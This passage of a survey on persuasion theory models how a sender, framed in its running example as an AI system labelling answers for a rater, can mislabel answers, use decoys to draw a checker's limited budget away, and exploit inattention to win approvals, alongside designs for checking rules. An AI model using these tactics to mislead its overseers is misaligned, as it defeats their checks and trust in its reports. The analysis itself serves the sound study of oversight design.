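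Downplaying is also risky if the teacher misjudges the cost of attention. Suppose the teacher uses the best policy for κ = 0.8, but the true value is 0.81. The student then stops separating the uncertain questions from the rest, and what she does learn is less accurate because the teacher has hidden some of the true and false answers. Her squared error is 0.39, compared with 0.22 under full disclosure. Exaggerating, by presenting every uncertain question as true, gives an error of 0.17 at any cost up to 1.5. A teacher who is unsure of the cost may therefore do better to exaggerate, even where downplaying is slightly better in theory.

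### If the receiver's effort counts

In every row of the table where the teacher withholds something and the student still pays attention, the student's answers improve but her total loss rises. At κ = 0.8, her squared error falls by 0.08, but her attention cost doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. The juror's total loss also rises, from 35 to 45, when the judge excludes the easy evidence.

A sender who gives the receiver's effort the same weight as she does can do no better than to disclose everything, however many issues there are. Full disclosure lets her choose any amount and kind of information, and she chooses what is best for her after accounting for effort, which is also what the sender wants. The case for withholding therefore depends on the sender and receiver weighing her effort differently. In the juror example, exclusion prevents 20 in losses from wrong rulings but adds 30 in effort, so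 it is worthwhile only if the judge gives the juror's effort less than two thirds of the weight she gives it.

Lester and colleagues defend ignoring effort in trials on the grounds that the mental effort of a few jurors is negligible compared with the importance of a correct ruling to the parties and to trust in the courts. This defence is weaker when only the person making the effort benefits from the decision. A student, for example, might reasonably accept a slightly lower score in exchange for a free evening.

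The disagreement also changes who gains from a lower attention cost. In the quadratic model, lowering the cost never makes decisions worse, since a policy that holds the receiver's full attention at one cost also holds it at any lower cost. But it can still hurt the receiver. When κ falls below 0.86, the teacher switches from exaggerating to downplaying, which takes more of the student's attention. Her squared error is the same immediately before and after the switch, but the extra attention raises her total loss from 0.45 to 0.52.

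These results, from the models of Lipnowski and colleagues, assume that ignoring information takes no effort. In practice, a long document takes effort to search, even for someone who wants only one paragraph of it. That effort gives a sender who fully shares the receiver's concern for her time a reason to leave things out, and it is closer to the overload that worried Simon.

So an omission does not show that the sender wants a different decision than the receiver would. The judge and the teacher withhold evidence, and the teacher mislabels some of it, although both want only accurate answers. A better test is to compare people who saw the edited evidence with people who saw all of it. If the first group decides more accurately, the editing helped their decisions, regardless of how much effort they spent. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) also attribute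 a well-meaning sender's manipulation of attention to the receiver having to attend to several things at once, but they allow for conflicting interests too, which give the sender a second reason to withhold information.

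## How a self-interested sender exploits limited attention

When 60% of an AI system's answers are correct, giving a rater the option to check them for a fee of 0.1 cuts approvals from 100% to 67%. If she can only read what the system writes, the system shows her nothing and she approves everything, however little effort reading takes.

An independent check can reveal facts the sender left out, but paying attention to the sender's message reveals only what the message contains. A sender who is happy with the receiver's initial opinion is therefore not harmed when attention becomes easier. Her attention matters to the sender only when the sender needs to change her mind, because in that case she won't approve if she ignores the message.

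### Giving the receiver a reason to read

In Bloedel and Segal's model, the receiver decides how closely to read the sender's message before it arrives. She then acts on her perception of the message, which may be mistaken. Paying attention lowers her utility by λ times the mutual information between the message and her perception. Mutual information is the expected fall in her uncertainty about the message, measured by entropy.

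The receiver spends effort to learn what the message is, even where noise in the message tells her nothing about the state. Take the 60% policy from the original example, which labels 60% of answers "correct" when only 30% are. Reading every label without error takes 0.67λ of effort. Only 0.19λ of that gives her information about whether the answers are correct, and the other 0.48λ goes to tracking which of the wrong answers are labeled "correct". If the labels were always true, she would learn more with less effort, 0.61λ.

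This receiver approves nothing under the 60% policy. The label "correct" leaves her at a posterior of 0.5, where approving is no better than rejecting, so she has no reason to read it and rejects everything. The sender has to make the label more reliable to get her attention. For λ = 0.2, the sender's best policy in the model raises the posterior after "correct" to 0.75. The sender puts that label on 40% of answers, and the receiver approves 35% because she misses some labels. Under full disclosure, she would approve about 30%.

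The sender's best posterior is 0.64 when λ is 0.1, and full disclosure is best for the sender when λ is 0.5. Bloedel reports that, in the model generally, the sender tends to disclose more when attention takes more effort.

A sender can also get around limited attention by making its case in stages. *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded* (Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with an example. A founder asks an investor for $0.6 billion for a business that is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or nothing. With the investor's full attention, the best pitch would succeed five times in six. But the founder has just a few minutes and can give only a strong short pitch or a weak one.

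The strong pitch succeeds half the time, but if it fails, the investor's belief drops to 0.2, which is too low for a second pitch to work. The weak pitch succeeds 40% of the time and leaves the belief at one third if it fails. A strong second pitch then succeeds 40% of the time, so the founder succeeds 64% of the time overall.

### Why a seller gives details

When there are more than two states, the sender also chooses how detailed its message is. In the earlier example, the platform's products range evenly in quality from 0 to 1 and cost 0.6. If customers read everything, the platform does best by giving a plain recommendation to every product with quality above 0.2.

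Inattentive customers make more mistakes when less is at stake, and a seller can exploit this. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a customer buys 40% of products overall. In the model, she buys 20% of the time when the message indicates a loss of 0.1 and 3% of the time when it indicates a loss of 0.3, for an average of 11%. If both products carried the same message, indicating an average loss of 0.2, she would buy only 8% of the time. At this overall buying rate, she therefore buys more bad products when the messages about them are precise than when they share one message.

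For good products the effect is reversed. If customers knew which products were only just worth buying, they would skip more of them, so the platform does better to send the same message about all its best products. Its best policy is to reveal the exact quality of products up to a cutoff and to say only that the rest are above it.

Useful detail also gives customers more reason to read the page, which changes how often they buy overall. The table compares the platform's best plain recommendation with its best detailed policy, calculated from the model for λ = 0.2.

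| | Plain recommendation (quality above 0.57) | Exact quality up to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 16.8% | 23.2% |
| Sold and worth the price | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Sold and not worth the price | 3.3% | 5.0% |

Bloedel describes a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's as distracting the receiver with such detail. In this example, the detail does lead to more bad purchases, but the customer is still better off with it than with the plain recommendation. She could have noted only whether quality was above 0.57, which takes the same effort as reading the recommendation.

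A sender that shares the receiver's preferences over actions wants her to make fewer mistakes, so it simplifies what it tells her. It describes the least important cases exactly and groups cases of middling importance with the most important ones. She can then skip the least important cases, and she reads the middling ones more carefully because they might be among the most important. A bare recommendation would be too simple, because she would sometimes ignore it.

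This works only because the receiver decides how much attention to give. Bloedel and Segal point out that full disclosure would always be best if her capacity for information were fixed. They also find that without commitment, even this well-meaning sender would exaggerate the stakes, and could at most tell her truthfully which action is right.

### When attention is too cheap

In Wei's *Persuasion under costly learning* (2021), the receiver's cost depends on what she learns about the state, not on what she learns about the message. As in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, she can ignore evidence at no cost, so she can take in everything the sender offers or any less informative version of it.

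To see what the receiver will read, suppose she gains 1 from a right decision and loses k times the average squared distance between her posterior and her prior. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) uses this form of penalty to restate Wei's results. The sender needs only two messages, "incorrect" and "correct", which give the receiver posteriors of a and b if she reads them fully.

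If she starts to let a few "correct" labels slip by, she rejects answers she should have approved. Each one costs her 2b − 1 in accuracy and saves her k(b − a)² in effort. If she instead starts to treat a few "incorrect" labels as "correct", each one costs her 1 − 2a and saves the same effort. She therefore reads everything if and only if

2b − 1 ≥ k(b − a)² and 1 − 2a ≥ k(b − a)².

The sender chooses the pair of posteriors that leads to the most approvals under these two conditions. The table gives the results for a prior of 0.3. The last column shows the receiver's payoff, net of effort, if the sender disclosed everything.

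| Attention cost k | Posteriors | Approvals | Right decisions | Payoff net of effort | Payoff with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 60% | 70% | 0.700 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0.53 | 57% | 73% | 0.718 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 0.59 | 51% | 79% | 0.745 | 0.895 |
| 0.82 | 0 and 0.70 | 43% | 87% | 0.773 | 0.828 |
| 1 | 0.07 and 0.70 | 37% | 85% | 0.754 | 0.790 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 and 0.70 | 23% | 79% | 0.720 | 0.727 |
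| 2.5 | 0.30 (she learns nothing) | 0% | 70% | 0.700 | 0.700 |

When paying attention takes almost no effort, the receiver will read a label that barely improves her decisions, so the sender gives her nothing better. As attention takes more effort, the sender has to make the labels more useful to her. She gains even after accounting for the extra effort, because the last few labels she reads take the most effort. To keep her from skipping those, the sender has to make every label useful enough to justify reading the hardest ones, so the easier ones benefit her by more than the effort they take.

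The receiver's payoff peaks when k is about 0.82. Above that, the sender would lose too many approvals by making "correct" still more reliable. Instead, it makes "incorrect" less reliable by applying that label to some correct answers. The two messages then differ less in what they imply, so telling them apart takes less effort. Beyond the peak, raising k hurts both parties.

If something made reading easier and lowered a receiver's k from 0.82 to 0.2, she would therefore be worse off, because the sender would change its policy and her share of right decisions would fall from 87% to 73%. If the sender kept its old policy, she would still get 87% right, with less effort. When the evidence that becomes easier to get is independent, Matysková and Montes's theorem for two states and two actions rules out such harm under its conditions.

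The sender wants independent checks to be difficult, but in this example it gains whenever its own messages become easier to read. A seller whose customers already lean towards buying might not gain from making its messages easier to read. In *Strategic Obfuscation*, Linhares and Monte (2025) model a firm that chooses how hard its product information is to process. They find that the firm may encourage customers to learn only part of it, which sustains sales but leads to mistakes.

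### Getting the message opened at all

Wei's receiver can skim, but some messages, such as an article behind a paywall, are useless until opened. In *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara 2025), the receiver's effort is the probability that she sees the message. If she sees it, she understands it completely, and if not, she acts on her prior. A given level of effort is equally burdensome whatever the message contains, so the sender must persuade her first to look and then to act.

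If every customer must pay the same fixed fee to look, the platform makes its message worth exactly that fee. If the message were worth more, the platform could recommend a few more bad products and customers would still look.

The table compares this reading fee with a fee for a perfect independent check. The products and price are the same as before, and in both cases the platform recommends everything above a cutoff. Reading is free in the last two columns.

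| Fee | Cutoff, fee to read | Sales, fee to read | Cutoff, fee to check | Sales, fee to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 77% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.035 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.39 | 61% |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.31 | 69% |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.10 | nobody reads | 0% | 0.20 | 80% |

A higher reading fee makes the recommendations more honest, because the platform has to add information to get customers to read them. A higher checking fee makes them less honest, because the platform adds information to keep customers from checking, and needs less of it when the fee already discourages them. Dall'Ara draws the same contrast with Matysková and Montes's model.

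The customer's payoff after the reading fee is zero in every row, the same as if she never looked. She makes better purchases as the fee rises, but the fee cancels the whole improvement. Wei's receiver does better because she can skim, so the sender has to make even the last bit of reading worthwhile. When a receiver can only read all of a message or none of it, the sender only has to make the message worth reading as a whole.

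Dall'Ara's main results are for customers who differ in how much effort looking takes and in how good their alternatives are. If most alternatives are of middling quality, with fewer very poor or very good ones, an optimal policy for the sender is to reveal quality exactly up to a cutoff and send a single message for everything above it. Bloedel and Segal's seller uses the same kind of policy because customers misread messages. In Dall'Ara's model, customers read messages correctly, and the sender uses the policy because it doesn't know how good a product each customer requires.

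As expected quality improves, the share of customers who would buy rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. At the low end, the platform gains by revealing which products are better, because the better ones win more customers than the worse ones lose. At the high end, nearly everyone already buys, so the platform gains more by grouping the best products with lesser ones to raise the group's average.

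Pooling the best products also loses the platform some attention. A customer whose alternative is better than the average product in the top group never looks, because no message could lead her to buy. Raising the cutoff for that group raises its average, so some of these customers start looking. Dall'Ara proves that, if all customers have the same cost per unit of effort, introducing a small attention cost therefore leads the sender to reveal more, and notes that Wei found the same pattern. Tailoring messages to each customer's account of her needs wouldn't help the sender, since a single public message can produce the same behaviour as any set of tailored messages.

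The sender may also value attention itself, as when a government earns advertising money from a broadcaster it owns. Dall'Ara shows that such a sender may split the top group into two messages. This gives people with good alternatives useful information, so more of them pay attention.

The model assumes that people pay more attention to more informative messages. Dall'Ara cites two studies that found more informative advertisements make people more aware of a product. The studies support the assumption but don't test whether advertisers censor good news.

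### Two senders competing for one reader

When two senders compete for the receiver's choice, she can turn to one if the other withholds information. Jain and Whitmeyer study a doctor choosing between two drugs, each of which works with prior probability p. Each drug's maker wants the doctor to choose its drug and decides how much to disclose about it. The doctor earns 1 if the drug she chooses works, and her attention cost for each drug has the same squared form as before.

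With a single sender, the receiver never gets full disclosure in this model. With two senders, an equilibrium exists in which both disclose everything if k is above 1/2 and the prior p lies between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). This range widens as k rises.

Suppose k = 1 and p = 0.5. The doctor reads about one drug until her posterior probability that it works is 0.25 or 0.75. If it is 0.75, she prescribes that drug. Otherwise, she prescribes the other one without reading about it. The drug she prescribes works 62.5% of the time. If the first maker withheld its results, she would read about the second drug to the same depth and choose equally well. Each maker gets half of her prescriptions either way, so neither gains by withholding.

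*Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) explains why the consumer can so easily switch her attention from one product to another. If she is 95% sure that one product is good, she has very little to gain from reading about another, so precise information about either product largely replaces information about the other. Because reading takes effort, she also never uses everything a maker discloses, so she can read more about one product if she learns less about its rival.

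When reading is free, full disclosure by both makers is no longer an equilibrium. A maker gains by never quite proving that its drug doesn't work, because a doctor who hasn't ruled the drug out will come back to it if she reads about the other one and finds it useless. Jain and Whitmeyer describe an equilibrium in which, for p = 0.5, her posteriors for each drug are spread evenly between 0 and 1. She picks the drug with the higher posterior, which works 67% of the time.

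With k = 0.55 and full disclosure, the doctor's choice works 73% of the time by the paper's formulas. Patients do better than when reading is free, but the doctor does worse, because her payoff after subtracting the effort of reading is 0.61 instead of 0.67. Competition gives her as much information as she would choose to read if nobody withheld anything, but she still has to make the effort to read it.

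Competition does not guarantee disclosure either. At any attention cost, there is also an equilibrium in which both makers disclose nothing. The doctor finds out how much a maker has disclosed only when she starts reading. If she expects nothing, she never starts, so a maker that disclosed more would go unnoticed.

*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that when attention is free, each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but full disclosure occurs only in the limit of infinitely many. The cost of finding another seller can also limit disclosure. In *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* (2025), consumers differ in this cost, and competing firms conceal information at the top of the range while disclosing fully at the bottom. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) also finds less than full disclosure,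 and shows that changes in search costs can either increase or decrease it.

Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion about competition, which is that firms competing for attention can supply so much information that consumers end up knowing less. Even a single firm may overload consumers on purpose when a regulator forces it to disclose something it would rather hide. Jain and Whitmeyer's doctor cannot be overloaded, because she can ignore whatever she doesn't want without effort. Whether a second sender helps a real reader therefore depends partly on how easily she can tell what to skip.

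## Fixed checking budgets and checking rules announced in advance

A rater with 100 answers to judge may have time to check only 20, however much she would gain from checking more. When a receiver instead pays a fee per check, the sender is limited by the threat that she will check any label that becomes too unreliable. A receiver with a fixed budget can't threaten to check everything, so she has to limit the sender through the checks she carries out. How well this works depends on which answers she checks and whether she chooses them before or after seeing the sender's evidence.

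### Random and targeted checks

In the original example, 30% of answers are correct, the approval threshold is 0.5, and the sender wins approval for 60 answers in 100, half of them wrong. Suppose the receiver can check a share b of all answers for free and a check reveals whether the answer is correct. If she picks answers at random, 60% of her checks fall on answers labelled "correct", and half of those expose a wrong one. Approval falls to

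0.6 − 0.3b.

If she checks only answers labelled "correct", every second check exposes a wrong one. Approval falls to

0.6 − 0.5b

until b reaches 0.6. She then checks every answer with that label, and the sender's gain is gone. Random checks remove the whole gain only if they cover all the answers.

| Share of answers checked | Approvals, random checks | Approvals, targeted checks | Right decisions, random checks | Right decisions, targeted checks |
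|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 54% | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| 40% | 48% | 40% | 82% | 90% |
| 60% | 42% | 30% | 88% | 100% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

These formulas are derived from the example and do not come from any of the papers. For a prior p below a threshold t, the same steps give p/t − bp(1 − t)/t for random checks and p/t − b(1 − t) for targeted ones. At a threshold of 0.8, a targeted check exposes a wrong answer only one time in five, but a budget of 37.5% is enough to remove the gain.

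The formulas also account for how the sender responds to checks. Under random checks, the sender gets 30% approval on the checked answers whatever it does, so only the unchecked answers affect its choice, and it uses the same policy as it would without checks. Under targeted checks, the sender would lose approvals overall by labelling fewer wrong answers "correct", even though the checks would catch fewer errors. With a budget of 20%, labelling 20 wrong answers "correct" instead of 30 would lower approval from 50% to 42%.

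### Why the sender can't offset random checks

A sender facing a weak lie detector can offset it by lying more, because an unflagged label is more believable than it would be without the detector. Random checks of the answers themselves don't let the sender lie more. If the receiver knows that nobody checked a particular answer, she learns nothing about it from the checks, so her posterior after "correct" is still 0.5, and one more false label would push it below the threshold.

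This is why automatic checks leave the platform's policy unchanged in Yang's model, and why lying more doesn't help against a device that both flags false labels and confirms true ones. Min and Ederer note that ordinary fact-checking has three outcomes (true, false and unchecked), whereas their lie detector has only two (flagged and unflagged).

How a checker reports its results affects how many answers the receiver approves. Suppose it tests 25 of every 100 answers at random. If it tells the receiver which answers passed and which failed, approvals fall to 52.5%. If it reports only the failures, the sender can label 40 wrong answers "correct" instead of 30. The checker catches ten of them on average, and the receiver approves the other 30 along with the 30 correct answers. Approvals are then back at 60%, even though the checker tests just as many answers. The checker could prevent this by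 publishing a list of the answers it tested.

### How the sender can draw checks away

The formula for targeted checks assumes the receiver commits to checking only answers she would otherwise approve. If she decides after seeing the labels, she will check wherever she is most likely to be wrong. In the example, this makes no difference for budgets up to 40%. Above that, the sender can use some answers as decoys to draw her checks away from others.

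Suppose the receiver can check 60 of 100 answers. The sender labels 60 answers "doubtful", 18 of which are correct. It labels another 17 "correct", 12 of them accurately, and the remaining 23 "incorrect". The receiver would be wrong 30% of the time if she rejected doubtful answers unchecked, and about as often if she approved answers labelled "correct" unchecked. She is therefore willing to use all her checks on the doubtful answers. She approves the 18 correct ones among them and all 17 answers labelled "correct", or 35 in total.

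If the receiver had been bound to the rule, the doubtful answers would not have helped the sender. The sender could have got at most 30 approvals, and the receiver would have made every decision correctly. The decoys work because once the receiver sees the labels, she has good reason to check answers she would otherwise reject.

### Setting the rate once the policy is known

*Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026) studies a receiver who commits to a probability q of learning the state after seeing the sender's policy but before receiving the message. Her cost rises with q at an increasing rate. For example, an insurer might decide how closely to inspect claims after learning what kind of evidence a policyholder will supply but before seeing that evidence.

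In the rater's case, let z be the share of all answers that are wrong but labelled "correct". It is 0.3 under the 60% policy. As long as the label still persuades her, z is also her chance of a wrong decision without a check, so she raises q until the cost of a little more equals z. The sender's gain is

z(1 − q).

More false labels therefore win the sender more approvals when the check fails, but they also make the receiver check more. Pramanik and colleagues show that the sender is never less informative than it would be without checks, and is strictly more informative if q responds strongly enough. In the example, this happens if a 1% rise in z from its level under the 60% policy would reduce the chance of escaping a check by more than 1%.

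For example, a cost of k[q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] satisfies their assumptions and leads the receiver to check with probability q = 1 − e^(−z/k). With k = 0.1, the sender does best to mislabel 10 wrong answers per 100 answers instead of 30. The receiver then checks 63% of the time, and the sender gets 33.7% approval. If she had fixed the same 63% before the sender chose its policy, the sender would have kept the 60% policy and got 41% approval. With k at 0.3 or above, her checking responds too weakly to mislabeling, and the sender keeps the 60% policy.

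The paper gives a condition under which the receiver benefits from the option to check. Under its assumptions about costs, the condition always holds if not checking is free. She could choose never to check and would still face a policy at least as informative as before. But choosing the checking rate before seeing the message wastes checks. With k = 0.1, 60 of every 100 answers are labelled "incorrect", and she checks these as often as the rest even though that label is always right.

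### Checking one part of a claim

A check may also cover only part of what the receiver wants to know. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire a worker with a good record in two previous jobs but has time to interview only one of the previous employers. The worker knows his record and may claim anything. The employer announces in advance how she will choose which previous employer to interview and under what conditions she will hire the worker.

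Suppose the employer wants to hire only workers who did well in both jobs. A worker who did well in just one can claim to have done well in both, and she won't catch him if she asks about the job he did well in. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, whatever rule she uses, the probability of rejecting a worker who did well in both jobs and the probabilities of hiring each of the two kinds of worker who did well in only one add up to at least 1.

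They use this constraint to find the rule with the fewest mistakes, and the rule turns out to be simple. The receiver asks for a full report and rejects if the report itself doesn't justify approval. Otherwise, depending on the report, she does one of the following:

- rejects it
- checks one particular aspect
- tosses a fair coin to decide which aspect to check
- tosses a fair coin to decide between rejecting it and checking one particular aspect

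When the receiver checks an aspect, she approves if it is as reported. She needs no randomness beyond a fair coin, and with two aspects the best rule leads to mistakes at most a third of the time.

In one of their examples, each of the two aspects has a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver wants to approve if the values add up to at least 1. She would approve half of all cases if she knew both values.

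| Rule | Wrong decisions | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Check the first aspect and approve if it is at least 1/2 | 25% | 50% |
| Ask for both values, check one at random, approve if it is as reported | 25% | 75% |
| Let the sender choose the aspect, approve if it is at least 2/3 | 17% | 56% |

The last rule is the best possible, even though the sender decides what the receiver sees. The receiver allows for this by requiring 2/3 instead of 1/2. The random check does badly because a sender with a low total can report one value truthfully and exaggerate the other, which works half the time.

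Random checks do better when neither aspect is very informative on its own. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each witness is equally likely to have given any of three accounts, learning one account doesn't change the odds that the two differ. If the judge asks the lawyer to report both accounts and checks one at random, he is wrong 17% of the time, compared with 22% under the best rule without randomness.

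Randomness can also help when a solution has three steps rather than two. If each step is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the receiver wants to approve the solution if at least two are right, her best rule is to have the sender name two steps and then check one of them at random. She makes mistakes in 19% of cases under this rule, compared with 25% under the best rule without randomness.

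### How the sender steers a single check

The employer in Glazer and Rubinstein's model announces her rule first, but the buyer in *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) hears the seller's claims and then chooses one attribute of the product to check. Each attribute is good or bad, and the seller wants to sell whatever the quality. In the equilibria Ball and Gao construct, the seller tells the buyer which attributes are the best, without saying how good they are. The buyer checks one of those at random and buys if it is good.

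They illustrate this with a product that has four attributes and is equally likely to have zero, one, two, three or four good ones. Its value to the buyer is the number of good attributes. Suppose the price is 1.5. If the seller says nothing, the buyer checks an arbitrary attribute and buys half the time. If the seller points to the best attribute, the buyer checks that one and buys 80% of the time, although a fully informed buyer would buy only 60% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the advice still raises his average payoff slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80.

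A second check can remove the seller's advantage. With two checks, that equilibrium no longer exists at a price of 1.5, but another does, in which the seller names the two best attributes and the buyer checks both. He buys only if both are good, which is exactly when the product is worth its price. Sales fall to 60%, and the buyer's payoff rises to 0.90.

The seller gains from steering only at moderate prices. If the price is low enough, the buyer would buy even after finding a bad attribute, so steering doesn't help the seller. If the price is too high, the buyer won't believe that checking a recommended attribute is better than checking one of the others.

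Ball and Gao also prove that in any equilibrium where the buyer can check only one attribute, a product with j − 1 good attributes sells, on average, at least (j − 1)/j times as often as one with j. The seller of the worse product can copy what the seller of the better one says, and the buyer notices only if he checks the attribute that differs. The proof uses only the seller's incentives, so this limit holds even if the buyer commits to a rule in advance.

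A rater who wants to approve a ten-step proof only if every step is right cannot reliably do so by checking a few steps. If she can check only one step, she must approve proofs with a single error at least 90% as often as flawless ones. If she checks three steps at random and approves when all three are right, she still approves a proof with one error 70% of the time.

### When one random check reveals everything

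In a different setting, one check can be enough to learn everything. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, consider a firm that wants to know a job candidate's skills in maths and coding but can test only one. The candidate wants the firm to believe that his total skill, the sum of the two, is as high as possible. The firm asks him what share of his total skill is in maths, and uses his answer as the probability of giving him the maths test.

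Suppose his maths skill is 0.6 and his coding skill is 0.2. If he honestly reports that maths makes up 75% of his total skill, the firm can work out the total of 0.8 from either test. If he claims that his skills are equal, the firm gives him each test half the time. It infers a total of 1.2 from the maths test and 0.4 from the coding test. The average is again 0.8, so he gains nothing by lying, and the firm learns both skills.

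Carroll and Egorov work out when a rule of this kind can reveal everything. With two skills, a rule can do so if and only if appearing to have both is worth no more to the candidate than the sum of what each would be worth alone. If only his better skill matters to his pay, for example, the firm can test the skill that he says is higher. If his pay depends on the weaker of the two, no rule works. A candidate with only one skill then gains so much by claiming both that the firm would have to test his missing skill every time. With one test, it can't do this both for candidates who lack the first skill and for those who lack the second.

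Approval with a threshold often fails this condition. Suppose the firm hires anyone it believes to have a total of at least 1. The candidate with 0.6 and 0.2 is never hired if he is honest, but he is hired half the time if he claims equal skills. The same problem arises for an answer that is worth approving only if two separate steps are right. The result is therefore more useful to a receiver who gives a graded score than to one who approves or rejects. It also holds if the candidate dislikes risk, because lying replaces a certain payoff with a gamble.

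### Which claims to make verifiable

A receiver with limited means of checking may also be able to choose what kind of claim to verify. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender that investigates the state in private, at no cost, and then chooses among the claims that its findings allow. The receiver cannot see how thoroughly the sender investigated, and the sender cannot commit to a policy.

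If the sender can prove that an answer is "at least 50% likely to be correct", but nothing stronger, it will investigate just enough to make that claim, because investigating further would let it make the claim less often. The receiver expects this, so she takes the claim to mean that the answer is exactly 50% likely to be correct. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the sender makes the claim about 60% of answers, and the receiver approves all of those, as she would under the 60% policy.

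If the sender can prove only that an answer is certainly correct, a partial investigation is useless to it. So it finds out the truth about every answer, and the receiver approves only the 30% that are correct. Escudé shows that a receiver who values information does best when only this strongest claim is verifiable. In the example, letting the sender also prove that an answer is 50% likely to be correct would cut the receiver's right decisions from 100% to 70%.

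Greater verifiability can help the sender without hurting the receiver. In Escudé's example, the prior is 0.25 and the sender earns 1 if the receiver's posterior reaches 0.4 and 3 if it reaches 0.8. If the sender can prove only that the probability is at least 50%, it earns 0.5 on average. If it can also prove that the probability is at least 90%, it investigates further and earns 0.83 on average, and the receiver learns more as well. But greater verifiability can hurt a sender who would rather say nothing, because a receiver who knows the sender could have proved good news will read silence as bad news.

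### Whether she will carry out the check

A receiver who announces a rule may not want to follow it later. If the threat of a check makes everyone honest, the check will find nothing, so she would rather save the effort once the message has arrived. This problem can be more serious the more she gains by announcing a rule. In the basic example, she could announce before the sender chooses its policy that she will reject everything unless the policy reveals which answers are correct. If the sender believed her, it would comply, since 30 approvals are better than none, and she would never need to check. But if it ignored her and offered labels that were right 90% of the time, she would do better to approve than to follow her rule.

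The objection applies less to Glazer and Rubinstein's rule. They prove that, with two aspects, the sender has a best response that makes the receiver willing to follow the rule even if nothing binds her to it. Suppose the four possible records in the hiring example are equally likely. Every worker with at least one good job claims to have had two, so given that claim, each of the three possible records has a probability of one third. The employer is willing to toss the coin because she would be wrong a third of the time whether she rejected the claim or checked either job and hired if it had gone well.

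She is only just willing, however, and would reject everyone without an interview if interviews cost her anything. With other probabilities, a check can be worth paying for. If 40% of workers did well in both jobs and 20% have each of the other three records, checking a claim of two good jobs reduces her chance of a mistake from 50% to 25%. Glazer and Rubinstein add that concern for her reputation, which their model leaves out, may also lead her to follow the rule.

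Carroll and Egorov show that the form of the question can matter too. If the firm asked for both skills and the candidate reported them truthfully, the firm would learn nothing more from the test, so even a tiny cost would be a reason to skip it. If the firm asks only what share of his skill is in maths, it still doesn't know how good he is, so it has a reason to test him.

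## Whether people check and respond as the models assume

The theorems assume that a sender can predict how the receiver will respond to evidence she has not yet seen. They also assume that the receiver draws the right conclusion from that evidence and checks exactly when a check is worth its fee. Economists have tested several of these assumptions on students and online participants who play for money.

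### Better detection without more lying

The most direct test, Samad and Rentschler's *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, concerns lie detection. In it, 240 students at Utah State University played a game that matches the earlier example with 100 correct answers out of 300. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, and the receiver earns $2 if she guesses correctly. The sender sets a probability of telling the truth for each colour, the computer produces the message, and a device flags a false message with a known probability. The receiver sees the sender's probabilities, the message and any flag. Each student played 20 paid rounds in a fixed role, with a new partner each time, at a detection rate of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%.

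Min and Ederer predict that senders will call twice as many blue balls "red" when the detection rate is 50% as when there is no detector. In an experiment with students, Samad and Rentschler find no meaningful change in lying as detection improves, and they conclude that fact-checking does help the receiver. With 60 students at each detection rate, about half of them senders, the experiment could have missed a small response but is unlikely to have missed a doubling.

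The table shows how much this could matter. The predicted figures come from Min and Ederer's formulas. The others assume a sender that calls half of the blue balls "red" at every rate. That share is an illustration, since the experiment establishes only that lying stayed flat.

| Detection rate | Blue balls called "red", predicted | "Red" guesses, predicted | "Red" guesses, lying fixed at half | Right guesses, predicted | Right guesses, lying fixed at half |
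|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 67% | 58% | 67% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 42% | 80% | 92% |

Samad and Rentschler say the theory predicts that fact-checking won't help, but in this game it predicts that only for detection rates up to 50%. At 75%, the receiver should gain even if the sender responds perfectly, so only the two middle rates test whether senders can cancel out the detector.

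It is less clear why the students didn't lie more. Samad and Rentschler suggest that they may have disliked lying, not been sophisticated enough to see the opportunity, or not trusted receivers to draw the right conclusion from an unflagged message. The last two reasons could fade as senders learn what works, but a dislike of lying might persist even with practice.

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, offer another reason why senders hold back from lying. People in their survey experiment expected truthful messages to persuade better than lies. In two laboratory experiments, senders recorded true and false video messages about news events and wrongly thought their true ones were more convincing. Reporting the colour of a ball leaves little room for a convincing delivery, so this belief may explain restraint in conversation better than in the urn game. The mistake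 protects the receiver by discouraging lies, as long as senders keep making it.

Other mistakes help the sender. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) randomly paired senders with receivers whose political party happened to be right or wrong about a question of fact. Paying some senders if the receiver rated them truthful made them less truthful, because they sent false information that suited the receiver's politics. They expected her to trust good news about her own side more than Bayes' rule allows.

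### A filter that receivers ignored

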